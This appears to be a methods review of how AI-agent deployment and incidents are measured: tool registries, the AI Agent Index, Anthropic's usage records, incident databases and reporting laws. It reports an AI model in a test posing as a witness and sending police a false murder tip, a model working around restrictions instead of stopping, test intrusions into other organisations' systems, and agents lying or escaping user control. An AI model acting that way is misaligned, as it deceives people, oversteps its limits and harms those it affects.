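The number of servers able to execute payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools rose 36-fold over the same period, which suggests that payments may have grown no faster than everything else, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. The count of payment servers would still matter to a regulator worried about the total amount of agent spending, but finding out whether developers are turning towards payments would require knowing those servers' share of all servers.

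The main argument for monitoring agent tools is speed. A server for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, an official version followed in April, and the company's website announced a wallet for agents in the middle of the year. A survey of financial firms would have detected the wallet even later. But this is a single example, chosen with hindsight. A fair test would check how many of all the payment servers published in early 2025 had led to anything a year later. Stein recommends tool monitoring as a first scan, followed by interviews and requests for usage data, but does not report what the authorities learned from any such follow-up.

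### What the list leaves out

Private tools are probably the largest gap. A bank has no reason to publish the server that connects an agent to its own payment system. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) similarly notes that outsiders cannot discover corporate and invitation-only registries through any public interface.

Tools built into products are missing too. Claude Code can edit files and run commands without any MCP server, and that is much of a coding agent's work. General-purpose tools are a different problem, because the list records what a tool does but not what an agent could use it for. An agent with a tool for clicking on web pages could book a flight or file a tax return.

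Even for public servers, the total depends on which registries and marketplaces are searched. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from five registries in mid-2025. A few months later, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 entries for servers and related software, and judged only 8,656 valid. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) drew on 17 marketplaces, including large Chinese ones that Stein did not search, and found 124,267 distinct projects, more than six times Stein's total. Some of the difference reflects growth, since the paper came out eight months after Stein's last snapshot, but the wider search also matters, since one marketplace run by the Chinese company Baidu had about 45,000 entries.

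The opposite error is to list servers that don't run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) measured this with a random sample. The official MCP registry held 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026. Afsar took the 7,258 active ones that install from npm and run on the user's own machine, drew 400 at random, and tried to start each once, without fixing anything or supplying credentials. Of these, 195 (48.8%) started, 53 needed credentials, 150 failed, and 2 were no longer available. The sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so roughly 3,200 to 3,900 of the 7,258 would have started under the same conditions.

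A sampling frame makes it possible to describe 7,258 servers from 400 attempts. Afsar ran the same test on a hand-picked list of 24 well-known servers, and 16 of them (67%) started. With so few servers, chance could explain part of the gap, but one would expect a larger share of servers on a curated list to start.

The sampling frame is also changing quickly. In February 2026, Stein chose not to use the official registry because it was only about a tenth of Smithery's size. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked that registry as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966 in 89 days, and by August it was larger than Stein's whole list. Some of those servers may have existed for months before their owners registered them. Afsar found that the share of the registry's servers that run only on remote machines rose from 43% to 50% between 14 July and 22 August. Users connect to these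 servers without downloading anything, so a measure based on downloads would miss half the registry.

### The AI Agent Index: 30 products in detail

Another approach is to choose a few important agents and describe them thoroughly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an academic project, covers 30 products chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and thirteen are platforms that businesses use to build agents.

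A product had to meet all four criteria of agency: it had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals (in practice, reliably make at least three tool calls by itself), be able to change its environment, and handle a variety of tasks. It also had to meet at least one test of importance: 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to certain industry safety or transparency initiatives. It also had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. Claude Code qualified because people can use it for more than code, but GitHub Copilot did not.

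Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products from public documents, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 products and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous products.

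An empty field means the researchers found no public information. The company may have run tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies offered substantive comments. The Index is therefore good evidence of what companies disclose, but weak evidence of how safe their agents are. It also doesn't represent agents in general, because its selection rules pick prominent products and exclude internal and specialised ones.

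### Why the two editions do not make a trend

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. The second covers 30 as of 31 December 2025. The two editions are easy to misread as a time series.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Test of importance | none | at least one of three |
| Specialised coding agents | many | excluded |
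| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
| Developers who replied | 36% | 23% |
| Published safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Documented external safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

A change in which systems were included could explain why the share with a published safety policy appears to have more than doubled in a year. The first edition included 18 academic projects, and university groups that release research agents seldom have a corporate safety policy. The second edition favours large companies, and a developer can qualify by signing a set of safety commitments. If someone had cut the 2024 list to 30 systems from major companies and kept all 13 systems with a policy, the share would have risen from 19% to 43% without any developer publishing a new policy.

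The fall in replies has a similar explanation. Staufer and colleagues attribute it to the first edition's academic groups, which replied more often than companies did. The researchers also changed the questions, keeping only 9 fields unaltered, adapting 16 and adding 16 new ones. Even "external safety testing" may not mean quite the same thing in both columns.

Staufer and colleagues call the second edition a revision rather than a repetition, and narrowing the list was reasonable for a study of the most influential products. An observatory that changes its rules can preserve its trend by applying both the old and new rules for one round. The difference between the two results shows how much of the change comes from the rules. If it can't apply both, it could compare only the products that appear in both editions, on the fields that stayed the same.

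A third project, *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), continuously updates a score for each of 50 agents, combining 18 public signals such as GitHub stars, downloads, social media discussion and benchmark scores. An agent gets zero for any sign of adoption that the project cannot observe, which penalises closed products. OpenAI's Codex scored 0.464 overall with an adoption score of zero. With the adoption score of Cline, an open-source rival, it would have scored 0.602, level with Claude Code at the top of its category. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their ranking still mixes an agent's popularity with how visible that popularity is.

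### Estimating what is on neither list

Every list of servers is incomplete. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many servers are missing. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

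For two lists with $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries, of which $m$ appear on both, the first list contains a share $m/n_2$ of the second. If the lists are independent, it should contain about the same share of the whole population $N$. So $n_1/N \approx m/n_2$, which gives

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one directory lists 6,000 servers, another lists 4,000, and 1,500 appear on both. The estimated total is 6,000 × 4,000 ÷ 1,500 = 16,000. Together the directories list 8,500 different servers, so about 7,500 would be on neither.

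Directories are rarely independent, however. Both are likely to include a popular server and to miss one that a student wrote for a single project. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The next table shows a population of 16,000 servers, with lists of the same sizes as before, but with popular servers more likely to appear on each list.

| | Popular | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
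| All servers | 4,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| On the first list | 3,600 (90%) | 2,400 (20%) | 6,000 |
| On the second list | 2,800 (70%) | 1,200 (10%) | 4,000 |
| On both | 2,520 | 240 | 2,760 |

The formula now gives 6,000 × 4,000 ÷ 2,760, or about 8,700, little more than half the true number. Applied to each group separately, it gives the correct totals of 4,000 and 12,000. In practice, grouping servers by popularity would remove only part of the error, because lists share other biases, such as toward servers with English documentation.

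Stein's data contain a real example. The two lists of prominent servers had 841 and 781 entries and contained 1,366 different servers between them, so 256 were on both. The formula gives a population of about 2,600, far fewer than the 19,388 servers Stein had verified.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the same server has different names on two lists and nobody notices, the overlap looks too small. Missing 300 of the 1,500 matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 16,000 to 20,000. Turnover has the same effect if the lists date from different days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 640 live servers on the internet over four scans in July 2026, and about 42% of confirmed servers vanished within three days between scans, according to Afsar's summary. An observatory should therefore copy all its lists on the same day and test a sample of entries to see how many still work.

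With a third list, each pair of lists gives its own estimate, and large disagreements between the estimates suggest that the lists are not independent. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three directories and found 862 servers on all three and 3,494 only on MCP.so. But lists that all favour popular servers could produce similar estimates that are all wrong.

Adding more public lists cannot account for private agents and their tools. The method only estimates how many servers were missed among those that could have been listed, which excludes a server inside a bank's own network. To count private agents and tools, an observatory would have to ask the firms that run them or get records from the developers whose models they use.

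## Anthropic's usage records: what a developer can see

Model developers hold the records of actual tool calls that Stein lacked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses such records to examine how much agents do unsupervised and how risky their actions are.

Part of the study covers Claude Code. Anthropic runs this product itself, so it can link requests into whole sessions and see when the agent started work, when it stopped, and whether the user interrupted. The rest covers the public API, through which thousands of customers connect their own software to Claude. For each API tool call, Anthropic has the agent's instructions and the preceding conversation, but it cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same session. It therefore analysed 998,481 randomly chosen calls individually.

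Claude Code provides complete sessions, but nearly all of them involve programming. The API data are more varied. Software accounts for about half of the tool calls, compared with 90% of the downloads that Stein could match to servers, and the rest include customer service, sales and finance. But an agent that reads a customer's file, drafts a refund and then pays it appears there as three unrelated events.

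### How the privacy tool groups records

Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading these records, so Claude reads them instead. It rates each API call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seems to be acting. The company's privacy-preserving tool then groups similar calls into clusters and averages their scores. One cluster, in which agents retrieve patients' medical records, averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. The tool then drops every cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers, presumably because a description of a rare use could identify the customer.

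This step can hide a new use until it is common. If the minimum were 20 customers, a use that spread from 5 customers in March to 15 in June and 25 in September would be missing from the first two reports and would look new in September. A single customer who ran a dangerous agent on an enormous scale would never appear. Averages can also hide extremes, since a cluster of 1,000 calls with an average risk of 2 could include ten calls with a risk of 9.

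The minimums probably don't affect the overall percentages, which Anthropic bases on the whole sample. Still, it would be useful to publish the share of calls in dropped clusters each time, because that would show how much is missing without exposing anyone. Outsiders have had few chances to examine the records themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data.

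### Turn length and supervision

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

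The 99.9th percentile of turn length is sensitive to who is using the product, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose one in 1,000 turns by existing users lasts longer than 45 minutes, and no turns by new users do. If new users come to account for half of all turns, only one turn in 2,000 will exceed 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile will fall even if existing users behave as before. Anthropic's possible explanations for the decline include the larger, more diverse user base and people returning from holiday to more tightly defined work. Separate figures for users who joined in different months would help test the first explanation.

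The company also argues that better models cannot fully explain the earlier rise, because turn length increased smoothly instead of jumping with each model release. This argument has some force, but the published line is a seven-day average, which blurs any jump, and users don't all switch to a new model on the day it is released. Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates output. Claude's Fast Mode is 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes, even though the user had delegated the same amount of work.

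Users supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

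Both curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day or more. These people may have auto-approved more often from the start. If a third of newcomers were enthusiasts who auto-approved 40% of their sessions, and the rest auto-approved 10%, the rate for all newcomers would be 20%. If only the enthusiasts reached 750 sessions, the rate at that point would be 40%, even though nobody had changed their behavior. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but testing it would require following the same people from early sessions to later ones.

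The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. New users can refuse an action at the approval prompt, but users who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt to stop one, so some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary, and that product features such as a planning mode may prompt them.

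### What Claude's labels can and cannot establish

In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

With nearly a million calls, the random sampling error on the 0.8% is about 0.02 percentage points. Errors in Claude's labels could distort the figure much more. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of reversible actions as irreversible, about half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. Any irreversible actions that Claude missed would make the measured figure too low.

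Anthropic checked Claude's labels for human involvement by hand. When Claude judged that no human was involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds, but only on the involvement it can see. A customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in the customer's own software.

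Simulated actions are harder to deal with. The riskiest cluster that Anthropic lists consists of agents writing hidden code to steal access keys, with an average risk of 6.0 and autonomy of 8.0. The company believes that many of these calls are security evaluations, in which nobody loses any data. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through. If these calls doubled, the cause could be more crime or more safety testing, and a regulator would want to respond very differently to each.

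All of this evidence also comes from one developer. If customers moved their riskiest work to another company's model, Anthropic's figures would improve even though agents as a whole were still doing the same work.

If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, such actions are probably concentrated in certain agents, but Anthropic would need to examine whole sessions to find out.

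### Correcting for agents that make many calls

A random sample of calls overrepresents agents that make many calls, as Anthropic acknowledges. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. Suppose half of all deployments make 100 calls each and half make 5. The busier half would produce 100 of every 105 calls, or about 95%. Anyone who treated the sampled calls as a sample of deployments would think that nearly all deployments were busy.

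The bias also affects anything related to the number of calls. If 90% of the busy deployments and 40% of the small ones have a safeguard, then 65% of all deployments have one. But in a typical sample of 1,050 calls, 900 of the 1,000 calls from busy deployments and 20 of the 50 from small ones would come from a deployment with a safeguard, or about 88% of the sample.

The remedy is to weight each call by one over the number of calls its deployment made. If $n_i$ is that number for call $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the deployment has a safeguard and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated share of deployments with a safeguard is

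$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i x_i / n_i}{\sum_i 1 / n_i}$$

In the example, the numerator is 900/100 + 20/5 = 13 and the denominator is 1,000/100 + 50/5 = 20. Dividing them gives 65%, the correct share.

Anthropic cannot apply this correction to its API data because it doesn't know $n_i$. Even a perfect record of its own traffic would miss calls that the same agent made through another company's model. Anthropic can partly work around this by using the conversation history that accompanies each call. A session normally has only one first tool call, so sampling only calls with no earlier tool call in their history would give each session roughly equal weight. This would overcount agents that clear their history or pass work to helpers, since each fresh start would look like a new session.

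The uncorrected figure is still the right one for a question about calls, such as how many irreversible actions agents take.

Figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show how much the weighting can matter. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured the shares of people's AI output that came from Codex and from ChatGPT. For the average engineer at a customer organisation, Codex produced 26.8% of the output, but it produced 88.3% of all those engineers' output combined. Many engineers did not use Codex at all, and those who did generated far more text. A companion article, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), gives the corresponding figures for OpenAI's own staff as over 85% and 99.8%.

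### Later Anthropic studies

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing roughly doubled, to about 20%. In the average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

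Anthropic compared some of Claude's labels with data the software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes, which is good evidence for that label. Judgments about users are harder to verify. Sessions with users whom Claude rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, and Claude bases its rating of expertise partly on what users ask it to verify. A user who asks for tests may therefore look more expert and leave more evidence of success, even if the code is no better. Anthropic compared only sessions with similar work and similar estimated value, but this would not remove the problem.

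The study also excludes non-interactive use, where nobody exchanges messages with the agent as it works. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. It is probably also the least supervised, so excluding it matters more for a study of agents' behaviour than for one of people's productivity.

Anthropic continues to publish usage studies, such as *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions, but its measures change from one study to the next. Anthropic rated autonomy from 1 to 5 in its June Economic Index report (2026), whereas the February study used a scale from 1 to 10. Nobody has established that a 3 on the June scale means the same as a 6 on the February scale, so doubling the June scores would not make them comparable. Anthropic could connect the two scales by having Claude rate one set of records on both.

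The June ratings are more useful for comparing products. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for general work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same tasks, and the rest because they used it to produce different things. The first section splits a difference between two periods in the same way.

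The June report also replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from mid-April would have exaggerated the importance of tax, and one from May would have missed the peak.

A product change disrupted another measure, the use of auto-approval. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks risky actions and lets the rest proceed without asking the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In February, Anthropic could treat auto-approval partly as a sign of trust, because users had to turn it on. Now new users who have never changed their settings also work without approving each action. Anyone who continued the February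 series past August would see a jump that had little to do with trust. Enterprise customers kept the old default for longer, so comparing their trend with that of the other plans could help separate the effect of the new default from a real change in users' habits.

According to the same announcement, users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, but an approval in the logs is weak evidence that a person examined the action. The February figure of 73% human involvement is therefore less reassuring.

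### Can anyone compare developers?

Three published measures of how long coding agents run look similar but have different definitions. One comes from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, in which a software vendor analysed Claude Code data from outside Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Code |
| Quantity | length of one turn | total length of a user's turns in a day | length of one turn |
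| Rule for timing | from start until the agent stops | leaves out gaps of over 30 minutes | activity between one human input and the next |
| Typical value | median of 45 seconds | median of 2.5 hours among OpenAI staff | very short |
| Extreme value | over 45 minutes (99.9th percentile) | about 71 hours (99th percentile among OpenAI staff) | over an hour (top 0.1%) |

OpenAI's figure can exceed 24 hours because it adds up agents that run at the same time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions would also give different results for a single turn. If an agent works for 10 minutes, waits 35 minutes for a slow test and works for another 5, the turn lasts 50 minutes by Anthropic's definition and 15 by OpenAI's. Even the two figures for Claude Code are hard to reconcile, since Jellyfish Research studied different users and may have treated pauses differently.

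The companies also differ in what they count as agent use. Anthropic counts tool calls on its API, while Johnston and colleagues treat everything in Codex as agentic and everything in ChatGPT as conversation, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used a tool, but so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, so most of these users' turns that used tools may well have taken place in ChatGPT.

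The definition of "active user" is no more consistent. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly active users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) reports that Microsoft counts anyone who has taken at least one intentional action in its Copilot assistant in the past 28 days as an active user. Someone who tried each product once, three weeks ago, would count as active for Microsoft but not for OpenAI. Microsoft also defines a "habitual" user as someone active in at least nine of the past twelve weeks, which is closer to what most people mean by using a product.

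Some measures rise when people make more requests, even if the requests don't get larger. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated the hours for requests from a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. If 1% of all requests were that large, someone who made 10 requests a month would have about a 10% chance of making at least one, and someone who made 50 would have about a 39% chance. The reported rise is probably too steep to come from more frequent use alone, but the share of requests above eight hours would better measure whether people delegate larger tasks.

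An employer that uses agents from several developers can apply one definition to all of them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on about four months of Microsoft's records of its own engineers, who had access to both Claude Code and a rival, GitHub Copilot CLI. The researchers could measure finished code changes the same way for users of both tools. For Copilot CLI, they also knew which engineers could have used it and did not, a denominator that Anthropic and OpenAI lack when they count their users. But Microsoft's engineers are not typical, and an employer's records cover only its own staff. To compare agents across many employers, an observatory would need developers to publish at least a few figures under a shared definition, alongside the ones they prefer.

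## AI incident databases and compulsory incident reports

Anthropic's usage records cover agents' ordinary work but contain little about the harm that failures cause. People looking for evidence of that harm usually start with two public collections of AI incidents. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news. Some governments have also passed laws requiring companies to report the most serious incidents, which might reveal cases that journalists never hear about.

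### An archive with human editors

The AI Incident Database encourages anyone to submit a report, even if they doubt that the event qualifies. Editors then decide whether to accept the report and whether it belongs to an incident already listed. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors need a public document that makes the allegation, but they don't rule on whether it is true.

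The definition of an incident requires that an event has occurred. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that submissions about risks that had not yet led to an incident piled up in the review queue for two years. The editors created a second category, called issues, for these submissions. A demonstration that an agent could be tricked into emptying a bank account would presumably be an issue, and a case where an agent actually emptied one would be an incident.

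In September 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database was number 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. These are serial numbers, so the true totals may be slightly different. In 2024 the database held just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025).

The editors are also adding entries somewhat faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. From then until 19 September 2026, the editors assigned another 444, or about 42 a month. But editors number a case when they process it, which can be long after the event. One of the newest entries in September 2026, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife, was based on a news story from October 2022.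 A month with many new entries may therefore only mean that editors had time to process old cases.

Entries also differ enormously in size. One covers a hiring platform that reportedly exposed data on about 64 million job applicants. Another covers a single fake-video lure that used the Irish politician Heather Humphreys. It was part of an investment fraud called Quantum AI, which began around 2020 and has its own entry, so the same fraud appears both as one incident and as several. Atherton says work is under way to make the main entry a hub for the rest.

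Atherton's roundup has no heading for incidents that involve agents, and two cases involving coding agents appear in different places. In one, a command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files. In the other, criminals tampered with a popular software package so that it used AI coding agents on developers' machines to search for passwords and other secrets. An analyst who wanted to find every incident involving agents would have to read the entries and apply a definition of "agent" to each.

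News reports often lack the details needed to tell whether an incident involved an agent. A recent entry concerns an AI scribe that added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. The software was using a tool, and might count as an agent, if it wrote to the record directly rather than leaving the doctor to paste in the text. Journalists have little reason to ask which happened.

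The AI Incident Database has developed a tool that classifies incidents with a language model, partly so that editors can apply new categories to old entries. The tool could add an agent label to the whole archive, but no classifier could recover details that the original reports left out. Somebody would also have to check a sample of the labels by hand, as Stein did for agent tools.

### A monitor that reads the news

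*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in the news. The monitor draws on a platform that scans 150,000 news sources and collects over a million stories a day. A service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event, and the monitor retrieves events with tags such as "generative AI" or "facial recognition". A small language model reads each event's summary and discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In September 2025, the two models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

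The OECD defines an incident as an event that involves actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss could therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident in the AI Incident Database, so adding the two collections' incident counts together would mix actual harms with near misses.

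Using two models in sequence keeps computing costs low, but the larger model cannot recover an event that the smaller one has discarded. If each model correctly kept 90% of real incidents, and their errors were independent, the pair would keep 81%. Replacing either model could change that share, and therefore the monthly count, even if the news stayed the same. The OECD has already changed its method once, in November 2024 (OECD, *Event Registry data*), so a chart that spans that date compares counts produced by two different procedures.

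A more basic problem is that the monitor can count many events as one incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an entry from 29 August 2026, summarises a news story about more than 300 events in July in which AI systems escaped user control, lied, ignored instructions or caused harm. The figure, nearly double June's, came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which finds such cases in public social-media posts. The monitor treats the story as one incident, and would probably have done the same if the observatory had found 150 events in July, or 3,000.

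The monitor could also count some failures twice. If one of the 300 made the news by itself, it would get its own entry as well as being part of the larger one. This is consistent with the monitor's rules, which group articles by news event, but it means that a count of entries is a count of news events, each of which may include any number of failures.

The same entry raises doubts about the automatic labels. The AI-generated explanation lists injury from cyberattacks and disruption of digital infrastructure among the harms, but the harm labels are "public interest" and "psychological". The system's task is labelled as chatbots and content generation, so a search by task would group these events with chatbots. The page has no label for agents, although a system that carries out a cyberattack must have tools. Each page carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official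 views, but the notice doesn't give an error rate for the labels.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was the police department's site for unsolved murders. In the tip, Claude posed as a witness who had seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page.

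According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude was instructed not to log in anywhere, open an account, give personal details, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but it was free to send forms.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
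| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Detection took 72 of the 83 days, even though both organisations had a record of the tip from the first night. The police had it in their tip records, but the notification email went to spam and nobody read it. Even if an officer had read it, nothing in the text would have shown that an AI wrote it. Anthropic had the transcript, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the company began reviewing old transcripts in July, started with cybersecurity tests, and left lower-risk tests like this one until last. An automatic search for submitted forms might have found the tip within days.

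Notifying the police took another nine days. Anthropic says it told them as soon as it completed its technical review. According to the police, however, the company had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it already knew enough to act. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection and reporting need different remedies, since a legal deadline could shorten the nine days but would do little about the 72 days it took to detect the incident.

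Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. The report withholds the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public can connect it to Philadelphia because the police issued a statement. Without that statement, a database editor might have listed the same event twice, once from each side's account, with no way to match the entries.

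Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal and attributes most of them to "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying this means that Claude, when it cannot complete a task, works around a restriction instead of stopping. The explanation fits the false tip poorly, since no instruction prohibited submitting the form. A better description might be that Claude treated a real form as an exercise. An incident database should keep the company's explanation separate from its description of what happened, because the explanation is more likely to change.

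The agent was also working for its own developer in a test, so a strict count of deployed agents would exclude the case. It is still relevant to deployed agents because the website and the murder were real, and a customer could give the same model a similar job. Anthropic kept the transcripts and eventually read them. Many customers would probably do neither, so an identical tip from one of their agents might remain unnoticed in a spam folder.

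### How delays distort a trend

Delays make recent months look quiet. Suppose 100 incidents occur every month, and 20% become public by the end of the month in which they occur, 50% a month later, 80% after two months and all of them after three. Someone who counted them on 1 October would get this series:

| Month of the incident | Share public by 1 October | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| June | 100% | 100 |
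| July | 80% | 80 |
| August | 50% | 50 |
| September | 20% | 20 |

Incidents appear to have fallen by 80% since June, although nothing has changed. If *n* is the number known so far, and *F* is the share that normally becomes public within the time that has passed, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n}{F}$$

For September, this gives 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100, the correct number. Epidemiologists make corrections like this for late death certificates.

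The correction depends on *F* staying the same. If companies began disclosing incidents faster, so that 40% of September's became public by 1 October, the known total would be 40 and the formula would give 200, making faster disclosure look like a doubling of incidents. Estimates of *F* also tend to be too high at first, because nobody has yet seen the longest delays. In December 2026, for example, any delay observed for an incident from that year is shorter than twelve months.

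Large reviews also complicate trends, because they disclose many old incidents at once. Before the Philadelphia report, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed three intrusions into other organisations' systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, dates the earliest intrusion to April and the disclosure to late July, a delay of about three months or more. Plotting incidents by disclosure date would show a burst in July. An observatory should therefore record separate dates for each incident's occurrence, detection, notification and publication, and plot trends by date of occurrence.

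### What the law requires

Three laws include requirements to report some AI incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, which both laws define mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

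| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | providers of high-risk systems | frontier developers | large frontier developers |
| Trigger | death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "critical safety incident" | much the same as California's |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
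| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | |
| Recipient | national market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | no general duty to publish reports | anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | annual report by the office |

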